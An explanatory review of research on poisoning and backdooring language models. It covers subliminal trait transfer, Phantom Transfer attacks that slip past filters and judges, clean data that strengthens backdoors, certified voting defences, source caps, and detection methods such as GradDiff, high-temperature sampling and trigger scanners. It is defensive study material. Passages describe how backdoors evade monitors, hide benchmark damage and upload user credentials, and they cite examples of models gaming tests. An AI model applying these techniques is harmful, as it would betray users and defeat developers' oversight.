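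The teacher is often the base model with an instruction to love owls, so its parameters are unchanged. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found in two open models that such an instruction acts much like a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers added to the model's activations. The student learns a similar vector during fine-tuning.

These experiments are easy to misread because, as *Measuring Subliminal Trait Transfer with Confusion Matrices* warns, fine-tuning on any data can change a model's answer to a question such as "What is your favorite tree?" Researchers may also be tempted to focus on the traits that happened to transfer. A convincing test needs a comparison model trained on clean data, and preferably many traits.

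### Phantom Transfer

*Phantom Transfer* turned the idea into a poisoning attack that works between unrelated models. A teacher model instructed to favour a target wrote short replies to the 52,000 requests in Alpaca, a public fine-tuning dataset. The researchers then discarded every reply in which a word filter or a language model detected the target. The remaining replies, such as a temperature conversion or a sentence rewritten in the passive voice, looked like data for teaching a model to be brief.

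The researchers arbitrarily chose Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin and the United Kingdom as targets. The teachers were Gemma-3-12B and GPT-4.1, and the main students were those two models, GPT-4.1 Mini and OLMo-2-13B. They measured success by asking each student 50 versions of "Name your favourite ..." and counting how often it named the target. Students trained on clean data almost never did. Nearly all combinations of teacher, student and target worked, though GPT-4.1 failed to produce effective data in favour of Stalin, perhaps because it wouldn't fully adopt the role.

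The attack's strength was hard to predict. With data from the same Gemma teacher, the attack in favour of Reagan scored 96% on Qwen3-14B and 6% on Gemma-4-12B, while the attack in favour of Catholicism scored 12% on Qwen and 38% on Gemma. In a wider test on 30 public figures, with students of 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, the attack raised scores for a large portion of the figures, and for more of them in the larger models. It is therefore unlikely that the four original targets just happened to be susceptible.

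They then tried 11 data-level defences. The table gives the percentage of questions on which GPT-4.1 Mini still named the target after training on the defended data. "Informed" defences used information about the attack that a real developer wouldn't have.

| Defence | What it did | Catholicism | Reagan | Stalin | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random removal | Deleted 10% of examples, for comparison | 66 | 78 | 59 | 36 |
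| Word frequency | Removed examples with unusually common words | 72 | 84 | 59 | 36 |
| Word frequency, informed | Compared words with a clean version of the same data | 68 | 84 | 57 | 34 |
| Language-model judge | Looked for suspicious themes, then removed matches | 74 | 62 | 47 | 34 |
| Language-model judge, informed | Knew the target and how the attack worked | 46 | 68 | 55 | 32 |
| Paraphrasing | Rewrote every reply with another model | 32 | 24 | 22 | 52 |
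| Activation clustering | Looked for a separate group | 56 | 64 | 49 | 30 |
| Spectral signatures | Looked for outliers along the main direction of variation | 72 | 78 | 65 | 36 |
| SPECTRE | Did the same with more robust statistics | 56 | 82 | 57 | 36 |
| Isolation forest | Looked for examples that are easy to separate from the rest | 50 | 68 | 76 | 32 |
| Poison classifier, informed | Had trained on labelled poison for all four targets | 34 | 56 | 0 | 36 |

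None of these defences stopped the attack for every target, though random removal was only a baseline and the poison classifier did eliminate the preference for Stalin. Paraphrasing cut the average score over the four targets from 60% to 33% for GPT-4.1 Mini and from 57% to 39% for GPT-4.1, a larger effect than the "marginal" one *Phantom Transfer* describes. Each score is based on 50 questions, so a ten-point difference between two individual scores could be noise.

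The word-frequency filter and the judge both caught every example of a cruder poison, an ordinary backdoor with an odd inserted trigger. On the Phantom Transfer data, no word-based or judge-based filter caught more than 6% of the poisoned examples. The word-frequency filter flagged 4% to 5% of the poisoned examples and 3.6% of the clean ones, so it barely distinguished them. Even the poison classifier identified an example's source only about 30% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing among its five categories.

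The failures of activation clustering, spectral signatures and the other outlier checks are less informative, because the main datasets were 100% poisoned and the checks had no clean majority to compare against. The checks might have failed on a mixed dataset too, but this test can't show whether they would.

A backdoor version used 50,000 examples, half of them clean. For the other half, the teacher paraphrased the requests while favouring Reagan and answered them while favouring Catholicism, again with overt references removed. The trained models named Catholicism more often when a question mentioned Reagan, and neither the informed judge nor paraphrasing prevented this either. The reverse pairing, with Catholicism as the cue for Reagan, worked much worse.

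### Resemblance and small counts are separate problems

Phantom Transfer is strong evidence that poison can resemble clean data closely enough to defeat a filter, but not that a small number of such examples would be enough. Its datasets contained thousands of poisoned examples, and the attack's success depended on their share of the data.

The researchers tested this by mixing clean and poisoned replies. A set with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean replies was as effective as one with 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean, so doubling the count at the same share made no difference. This comparison is weaker than it sounds because both mixtures may simply have failed. The same team's follow-up post, *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning*, reports that a mixture with a higher share of poison, half clean replies and half poisoned replies to open-ended requests, had no effect. That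 failure is still informative, since 5,000 poisoned replies to open-ended requests, with no clean data, produced the target in more than half of the answers.

A reader's comment under the post suggests why the result differs from that of Souly and colleagues. Their backdoor needed a rare trigger that clean data didn't contain, whereas Phantom Transfer's main attack changes the model's attitude in general, so every clean reply counteracts it. Clean data also weakens subliminal learning without a trigger. Clarke and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Schrodi and colleagues in which the transfer almost stopped when a quarter of the data came from an unbiased teacher.

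Someone who can place 250 pages on the web therefore can't use Phantom Transfer as it stands. The attack suits a supplier who provides most of a fine-tuning dataset. Developers could also cause a similar problem by accident when they train on another model's outputs. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail* examines why unwanted traits still pass from teacher model to student after developers filter such data. It considers subliminal learning and a simpler explanation, that some examples show the trait too mildly for the filter to catch.

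Nobody has identified what the poison in the Phantom Transfer data consists of. Phantom Transfer proposes that all large models learn common associations between a subject and certain wording or framing, which would explain why the attack works between unrelated models. Open-ended prompts, such as a request for a story, give the teacher more room to express these associations than arithmetic does, and they produced stronger poison. A steering vector explains the poison less well. When the researchers applied one to a teacher, its replies openly praised the target, but in most cases students trained on those replies named the target or something close to it less than 20% of the time.

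### Comparing gradients with a clean copy

In *GhostBusters* (November 2026), Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda showed that the planted preference leaves a trace that software can find. Their method, GradDiff, compares the gradients from the poisoned data with those from a clean version of the same data. A gradient gives the direction in which training on an example would change the model, so two replies that look equally harmless can still have different gradients. Using GradDiff doesn't require knowing the target in advance.

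These details come from Barlark's *Researchers Find the Ghost, Admit It Only Haunts the Lab* (2026), an AI-written summary of the study. The data consisted of 4,000 poisoned replies, each paired with a clean one, and Gemma-3-12B was both teacher and student. For the four targets, GradDiff returned the themes of British spelling, devotional language, US politics and Soviet history. None of these names a target outright, but an investigator could easily infer the target from each. A similar comparison of activations gave themes less clearly connected to the targets.

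Once the researchers knew the trait, they could estimate which replies contributed most to it. According to Barlark, replacing the top 1% of the poisoned replies by this estimate with their clean versions cut the rate at which the student named the target from 63% to 31%. Replacing the same number at random cut it only to 61%. When the researchers started from clean data and added half of the poisoned replies, the half chosen by their method gave a rate of 66%, while a random half gave 0%. A small part of the data therefore seems to cause much of the effect, even though a reader can't tell which part.

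The method mainly needs a clean version of the data, ideally with one clean reply for each poisoned one. A researcher who made the poison has this, but a developer who bought a dataset or collected it from the web usually doesn't. Generating new replies with a trusted model might provide a substitute, though any difference in style between the two models would also appear in the gradients. The methods also took a lot of compute and may be hard to apply to the largest models. Rosser and colleagues chose Phantom Transfer as a controlled testbed. Barlark reports that they consider it unrealistically favourable and that their first attempts in more realistic settings failed.

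### When clean data completes the backdoor

Clean data weakened the poison in Phantom Transfer, but Clarke and colleagues found that it strengthened the poison in a different design, which they therefore call homeopathic learning. They instructed Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue 5,000 lists of numbers for a user with a particular first name. The lists contained no German words, and a student model trained on them alone never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 lists that Qwen3-8B had continued without the German instruction, for users with other names or no name, the student answered in German 72% of the time when a question included the particular first name, and never otherwise.

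The longer training that comes with adding clean data doesn't explain the result. When the student trained on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone for just as many steps, it still gave no German answers. Even 20 times as many poisoned lists, with no clean ones, produced at most 4% German answers. In datasets of 30,000 lists, the backdoor was strongest when 30% of the lists were poisoned, with 59% German answers, and it was absent when all of them were poisoned.

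In a second experiment, the poisoned examples showed harmful behaviour, with an assistant gaming the test for a task instead of doing the task well. The instruction in these examples asked only for a passing grade. Developers sometimes add such an instruction, called an "inoculation prompt", hoping the model will connect the bad behaviour with the instruction and behave well without it. The clean examples were the model's own honest answers to similar tasks under an ordinary instruction.

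When all 970 training examples were poisoned, 7% of the student's answers to general questions were misaligned under the inoculation prompt, compared with 4% for the untrained model. When only about 194 of the 970 (20%) were poisoned, the figure rose to 16%, though it stayed near 4% under the ordinary instruction. The 7% and 16% figures are the highest rates each run reached, averaged over three runs, so they overstate how misaligned the finished models were.

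A small image classifier showed the same pattern. The researchers put a white patch on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 and labeled them as 7s, then tested whether the patch would also make the classifier mistake a 5, 6, 8 or 9 for a 7. It did so 10% of the time with no extra clean data, 61% when they added 9,000 ordinary images of the digits 0 to 4, and 6% when they instead added 9,000 of 5, 6, 8 and 9.

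### Why contrast helps

In the poisoned lists of numbers, the task and the trigger always occur together, so a learner can't tell which of them goes with German. Clarke and colleagues explain the results with ridge regression, a method that fits the data while penalising large coefficients. Let *u* be the part of the trait that the model attributes to the task and *v* the part it attributes to the trigger. With *n*ₚ poisoned and *n*꜀ clean examples, their model amounts to choosing *u* and *v* to minimise

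*n*ₚ(1 − *u* − *v*)² + (*a* + *q n*꜀)*u*² + *c v*²

The first term requires the task and trigger together to account for the trait in the poisoned examples. The constants *a* and *c* are the penalties for attributing the trait to the task and to the trigger, respectively. The task affects far more of the text than the trigger, which is a single name, so a small coefficient on the task is enough and *a* is much smaller than *c*. *q* measures how closely the clean tasks match the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. Each matching clean example adds a further penalty for attributing the trait to the task, because it contains the task without the trait.

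At the minimum, (*a* + *q n*꜀)*u* = *c v*. With no clean data, the task therefore receives *c*/*a* times as much credit as the trigger. Solving for *v* gives the strength of the backdoor in an ordinary conversation, where the trigger appears without the task:

*v* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*n*ₚ + *c*/(*a* + *q n*꜀))

The table uses the constants that Clarke and colleagues chose for illustration, *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500, with clean tasks that match exactly (*q* = 1).

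| Poisoned examples | Clean examples | Strength of the backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0 | 3% |
| 100,000 | 0 | 3% |
| 5,000 | 1,000 | 37% |
| 5,000 | 10,000 | 69% |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 76% |
| 500 | 100,000 | 25% |
| 50 | 100,000 | 3% |

Extra poison can't make up for missing clean data, because it doesn't separate the task from the trigger. Clean data can't make up for too little poison either, since in the experiments Qwen3-8B needed about 500 poisoned lists among 100,000 clean ones before it learned the backdoor.

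The model also predicts that unrelated clean data won't help the poison work, and the results mostly agreed. Replacing the clean lists of numbers with general instructions removed the German backdoor completely. In the misalignment experiment, mathematics problems left the rate at 6%, but general instructions raised it to 10%, so ordinary fine-tuning data may sometimes provide enough contrast.

Other findings don't fit. Another student, Gemma-3-4b, learned the German backdoor from 50,000 poisoned lists with no clean data, which the formula rules out. In the number-list tests on Gemma, the effect also disappeared when the researchers replaced AdamW, a version of the usual optimiser, with plain gradient descent.

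More clean data does not always strengthen a backdoor. When poison was so rare that a batch contained less than one poisoned example on average, adding clean data weakened the effect instead. Pretraining poison is usually much rarer than that, and Clarke and colleagues tested only small models, mostly with LoRA fine-tuning.

### Testing a batch of data on its own

A cautious developer who doesn't want to rely on reading a supplier's data or scoring it with statistics might fine-tune a test model on the new batch, question it, and accept the batch if its answers seem normal. With the 5,000 poisoned lists of numbers, the test model would have produced no German, even when the questions included the right name. The backdoor would appear only after the developer mixed the batch with similar clean data.

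Any check that scores examples independently has the same limitation. It gives the 5,000 lists the same scores with or without the 100,000 clean ones, even though only one of the two datasets produces a backdoor. The check might still flag the lists, for example if it recognised their source, but a developer can't predict from the scores alone what a model will learn from the combined data. They would have to test the full mixture with questions that include the trigger.

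Searching the data for possible triggers won't always help. In *Winter Soldier* (2025), Bouaziz and colleagues poisoned pretraining data so that a language model learned a secret response to a secret prompt. Neither the prompt nor the response appeared anywhere in the corpus, so even an auditor who knew both couldn't have found them by searching it.

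## Defences that do not depend on finding the poisoned examples

A developer who can't identify the poisoned examples can still try to limit their effects. Training a backdoor away works best when the developer already knows the behaviour, and rewriting documents removes unusual triggers but leaves planted claims in place. Developers can also train many models and combine their votes so that a few poisoned examples can't decide the result, limit how much each source contributes, or look for the backdoor in the finished model.

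### Training many models and taking a vote

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) introduced a way of training classifiers that mathematically guarantees a limit on the effect of poisoning. The method splits the training set into parts, trains a separate model on each, and classifies an input by choosing the label that most models vote for. A hash of each example determines which part it joins, so adding a poisoned example doesn't move any others and can affect only one model.

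The guarantee assumes the worst, that a single poisoned example gives the attacker full control of one model's vote. The attacker can then take a vote from the leading label and give it to the runner-up, which cuts the lead by two. The result can't change as long as

lead > 2 × (number of poisoned examples)

To withstand 250 poisoned examples, the leading label must be ahead by at least 501 votes, so the developer needs 501 models even if they all agree. If 80% of the models chose the leading label and the rest chose the runner-up, the developer would need 835 models.

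This defence does not require clean training data. If the winning answer leads by 501 votes, removing any 250 training examples would not change it, even if an attacker inserted all 250, so the developer does not need to know which examples are poisoned.

Levine and Feizi tested the method on three image datasets. The median certified count in the table is the number of added or removed images at which half of the test images were still correctly classified and covered by the guarantee.

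| Dataset | Training images | Models | Median certified count | Accuracy of the vote | Accuracy of a single model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 60,000 | 1,200 | 448 | 95.9% | 77.0% |
| Handwritten digits | 60,000 | 3,000 | 509 | 93.4% | 49.5% |
| Road signs | 39,209 | 50 | 20 | 89.2% | 73.9% |
| Road signs | 39,209 | 100 | 4 | 55.9% | 35.6% |
| CIFAR-10 photos | 50,000 | 50 | 9 | 70.2% | 56.4% |
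| CIFAR-10 photos | 50,000 | 250 | 5 | 55.7% | 35.2% |
| CIFAR-10 photos | 50,000 | 1,000 | None | 44.5% | 23.2% |

A model can learn a lot about handwritten digits from 50 images, so the combined vote of 1,200 weak models was accurate. Photos are harder to classify, and when 1,000 models were each trained on about 50 photos, their combined vote was wrong more often than right. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) improved the guarantees by using each example to train several models, but each model still has to learn from a small part of the data.

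*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a learner needs at least *m* clean examples to get an input right, no defence can withstand more than roughly *n*/*m* poisoned examples in a dataset of *n*. If the conjecture is true, voting comes within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided the models learn as efficiently as possible. The limit grows with the dataset. In ordinary training, more clean data barely weakens a backdoor, but a developer who splits the data can use the extra examples to train more models and guarantee resistance to more poisoned examples.

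Dividing pretraining data among 501 models would severely limit the size of each one. If the developer had 260 billion tokens, each model would get about 519 million. At 20 tokens per parameter, that suits a model with 26 million parameters, compared with 13 billion for a single model trained on everything. With 15 trillion tokens, each model could have about 1.5 billion parameters. The developer would also have to run all 501 models for every answer.

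The actual protection could be much stronger than the guarantee, because one document rarely controls a model. If corrupting each model took 100 to 250 documents, as in the gibberish experiments, an attacker would need 25,000 to 63,000 documents to control 251 of the 501 models. This is a rough guess, since the smallest model in those experiments had 600 million parameters.

### Guarantees for generated text

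Unlike a classifier, which gives one label, a language model writes a sequence of tokens, and changing one can change all the later ones. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) handles this by having the models vote on each token in turn, or on whole phrases.

They also distinguish a guarantee that the answer will not change at all from a weaker one that it will not change to a particular harmful answer. The weaker guarantee is often what matters, since a cleaning tip can begin with a different word but must not recommend a dangerous mixture. Suppose 300 of 500 models vote for one token, 150 for a second and 50 for a harmful third. An attacker who controls 76 of the models voting for the first token can make the second one win, but needs 126 to make the harmful token win because it starts with fewer votes.

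In their largest test, Ghitu and Wicker split 50,000 fine-tuning examples of tool use into 500 parts of 100 and trained a 1-billion-parameter model on each. For the median test request, an attacker would have to change at least 249 examples to make the agent call a different tool. The choice protected by this guarantee can still be wrong. The agent chose the correct tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% without fine-tuning. Answering a request took 150 seconds on one graphics processor instead of 0.3, though running the models in parallel on many processors would remove most of the delay.

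The count of 249 nearly matches the number of documents in the gibberish attack, but it covers only the fine-tuning data. All 500 models started from the same pretrained model, so if that model already had a backdoor, they could all inherit it and vote for the attacker's answer.

It's less clear whether voting protects against triggers. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) says it does, as long as the trigger has no effect on a model trained without poison, but Ghitu and Wicker list triggered backdoors as an open problem. The vote-counting argument applies to any fixed input, including one that contains a trigger, but a guarantee for an input without the trigger doesn't extend to the same input with it. A developer who doesn't know the trigger can't check triggered inputs in advance, so they would have to count the votes for each input as it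 arrives and treat a narrow lead as a warning.

Ghitu and Wicker also attacked a smaller committee of 20 models by poisoning 10% of the preference training data. Across three models and four targets, the attack succeeded up to 48.9% of the time against a single model and at most 5.7% of the time against the committee. If the poison was spread evenly, each member trained on the same share of poisoned examples as the single model but only a twentieth as many of them. The drop is consistent with the count mattering, but the members also trained on less data overall, and the voting would have helped too.

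### Limiting what each source can contribute

Another approach is to control where the data comes from. If a developer records the origin of every document, they can remove everything from a source after finding one bad document from it, although keeping these records doesn't stop poison from getting in.

Using only trusted sources is difficult. ServiceNow's *Down the rabbit hole of back doors in the AI supply chain* points out that an attacker could contribute poisoned examples to an open dataset that developers already trust. Clean data at one stage of training isn't enough either. Hu and colleagues planted a backdoor during pretraining, and it survived post-training on entirely clean data.

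A cap limits how many documents the developer accepts from one source. If an attack needs *K* documents and the cap is *c*, the attacker needs at least *K*/*c* sources. The cap should be a fixed number rather than a percentage of the dataset, because allowing each website 0.01% of 260 million documents would let one site supply 26,000, about a hundred times the number in the gibberish attack. The developer should also cap the amount of text from each source.

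With a cap of 10 documents per website, an attacker who wants to place 250 documents needs 25 websites. If each website costs $10 to register, the total is $250. An attack that needed 0.1% of the data would require 26,000 websites and $260,000. Caps are therefore a much weaker obstacle to an attack that needs only a fixed number of documents, unless new sources are expensive or slow to create.

A cap on each website also works badly for large shared sites. Keeping only 10 Wikipedia articles would discard millions of good ones, but exempting Wikipedia would let anyone who can edit it add poisoned text. A developer could cap each editor or account instead, though one person can open many accounts. An attacker can also stay under a limit of 10 per website by leaving one comment on each of 250 other people's websites.

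Caps look more useful when the developer can check who the contributors are. *SilentCall* found that its backdoor needed 750 poisoned examples. If contractors write the fine-tuning data and each can supply at most 10 examples, that attack would take at least 75 of them working together. Caps may also suit code. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes a 2025 experiment that planted a backdoor in a code model with about 20 poisoned samples out of 450,000, and warns that one compromised repository can be enough. A cap of 10 samples per repository would force an attacker who needs 20 to compromise a second one.

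A developer could also combine caps with voting by assigning whole sources, instead of single documents, to the parts. Each source would then affect only one model, so a lead of 501 votes would withstand 250 malicious sources, however many documents each supplied. Large sources would make the parts very uneven, so the developer would still need to limit the size of each source.

Recent accounts of practice focus more on finished models than on their training data. *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), a study of backdoors in coding agents, notes that users know little about how downloaded models were trained and that no established procedure can certify a model free of backdoors. *SilentCall* adds that many people run compressed copies made by someone other than the original publisher. Whoever makes the copy could add a backdoor, and a careful record of the original training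 data wouldn't protect users from it.

### Testing the finished model

A working backdoor must be in the model's parameters, whether it took 250 poisoned documents or 250,000 to create it, so testing the model avoids the problem of finding a few documents among millions. But a tester who doesn't know the trigger has to find the one unusual condition under which the model misbehaves. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes this as the main difficulty.

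*SilentCall* reports tests of four ways to detect its backdoor, which makes an agent upload the user's credentials when triggered by a date. The four methods differ a lot in what the defender needs to use them.

| Method | What the defender needs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Checking each command before it runs | The agent's commands and the conversation | Caught every malicious command and wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate ones |
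| Sampling at high temperature | The model's parameters and a way to recognise the malicious command | The command appeared on 2% to 4% of prompts without the trigger, and never from a benign model |
| Comparing parameters with a benign model | The original model and the recipe for fine-tuning it | The backdoored models had changed 2.2 and 1.5 times as much |
| Alignment benchmarks | The benchmarks and a benign model for comparison | No reliable difference |

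The first method monitors the agent's commands instead of examining the model. A small classifier screens every command, and a language model then reads the conversation to decide whether the user's request justifies the ones that look dangerous. The monitor caught every malicious command in the test, but they were all the same upload in different contexts, so the result doesn't show that it would catch other attacks. It would also raise about 17 false alarms per 1,000 legitimate commands.

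High-temperature sampling makes a model produce unlikely tokens more often. A temperature of *T* raises each token's probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to 1. A token that is 10,000 times less likely than the most likely token at the usual temperature of 1 is only 100 times less likely at a temperature of 2. At a higher temperature, a backdoored model that almost never starts the malicious command without the trigger will occasionally start it.

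The researchers sampled their models' responses to 1,000 ordinary prompts, and did this ten times for the backdoored models. The benign model, fine-tuned on the same conversations without the poisoned copies, never produced the upload in 12,000 trials. If a model produced the command 2% of the time, about 150 prompts would give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, so this test takes little compute.

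Recognising the command is harder. The researchers searched for the exact text of the upload, which a real defender wouldn't know. They suggest using the classifier from their monitor instead, but they haven't tested this on other attacks. The full monitor's false alarm rate of 1.73% is close to the leak rate, so a tester would also need to know how often a clean model sets it off. An attacker can also make the leaks rarer. In *SilentCall*, reinforcement learning that penalised producing the command when the trigger was absent reduced leaks from 3.0% to 2.1% in the smaller model.

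Comparing parameters takes much more work. For each block of parameters, the researchers found the cut-off where the fraction of parameters below it differed most between the fine-tuned model and the original. This maximum difference is called the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic. They used the largest statistic from any block to measure how much fine-tuning had changed the model.

| Model | Change after benign fine-tuning | Change after poisoned fine-tuning |
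|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0030 | 0.0067 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0280 | 0.0410 |

No single threshold would work for both model sizes, since benign fine-tuning changed the larger model four times as much as poisoned fine-tuning changed the smaller one. The defender needs a benign model trained with the same recipe, and a dishonest publisher can lie about the recipe. The researchers haven't tested how much mismatch between recipes the method can tolerate.

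It is also unclear whether the result holds when poison is rare. About half of the conversations used to train the backdoored models were poisoned, so it isn't surprising that their parameters changed more. In a pretraining attack with 250 documents, the changes caused by the poison might not be visible among those caused by billions of clean tokens, and the defender would have to pretrain a clean model to find out.

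### Why standard benchmarks showed nothing

The backdoored 8-billion-parameter models scored within 0.6 percentage points of the original on the average of 18 benchmarks. Four of the benchmarks measure safety, bias or truthfulness, and these didn't distinguish backdoored models from benign ones either. The backdoored models scored better than the benign model on one of the four, and the larger backdoored model differed noticeably from the benign one on another. The researchers had only one benign training run, so they couldn't rule out chance as the cause of that difference.

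Benchmarks measure average behaviour, so they miss a backdoor if none of their questions contains the trigger. Hu and colleagues found this with pretraining poison, where their largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on tests of general ability, compared with 58.3% for the clean model.

*SilentCall* covers one trigger, one fixed command and two fairly small models from the same family. A backdoor with more varied behaviour would be harder to recognise when it leaked, and larger models may leak more or less.

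### Searching for the trigger

Microsoft's "Trigger in the Haystack" scanner searches a suspect model for the trigger. It samples text from the model, which may repeat poisoned training data it memorised, then looks for recurring strings and tests how strongly they affect the model. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, the scanner recovered a working trigger from most of the six models trained to write insecure code. It mainly suits triggers that are fixed strings.

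A trigger that is a topic is much harder to find by sampling text from the model. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) sampled 512 texts from a model with a backdoor related to the Harry Potter books. Only one text was related to the books, and even that one would not have activated the backdoor.

A monitor can also look for the moment when a model starts to misbehave, without knowing the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites experiments in which simple classifiers reading a model's activations separated these moments from ordinary ones almost perfectly. But researchers had built those backdoored models for study, and an attacker who knew about the classifier could train the model to evade it.

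### Microsoft's work on poisoned datasets and checkpoints

Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warned in *Trained to betray* that poisoned datasets and model checkpoints can make coding agents run malicious code. Syros and colleagues measured how such an attack works when the attacker fine-tunes and publishes a model.

One experiment added poisoned examples, each with a matching clean example, to about 2,400 solved coding tasks. With up to about 240 poisoned examples, the attack never worked on code unlike the training tasks, though it sometimes worked on familiar tasks. With about 600, it succeeded on unfamiliar code 33% to 63% of the time, and with about 1,200, it succeeded 84% to 95% of the time. The number of original clean tasks stayed the same, so these results can't show whether the number of poisoned examples or their share of the data mattered. They do show that testing on familiar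 tasks can give the wrong idea of how a backdoor will behave on unfamiliar ones.

Poisoning made the models worse at ordinary coding, which might have exposed the attack. The researchers then repaired the damage with a short round of reinforcement learning. On one coding benchmark, the smaller model's score fell from 31.0% to 24.1% after poisoning and rose to 35.6% after 12 steps of repair, while the attack still worked 96% of the time. Someone choosing by that score would have picked the backdoored model over the original. The larger model recovered less fully.

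A monitor that reads the model's written reasoning might notice this backdoor even if the final reply looks harmless, because the poisoned examples taught the model to mention the trigger in its reasoning before acting. When the researchers left this reasoning out of the training examples, the backdoor's success rate on unfamiliar code fell to 1% or less.

An attacker who controls the model may not need poisoned data. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports giving a capable agent a hidden backdoor by editing fewer than ten neurons. The technique, called Lazarus, requires no retraining (Pogorelec, 2026, *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*), so even a perfect inspection of the training data would find nothing. But Microsoft also found that advanced AI agents could spot the unusual edits in the model's parameters.
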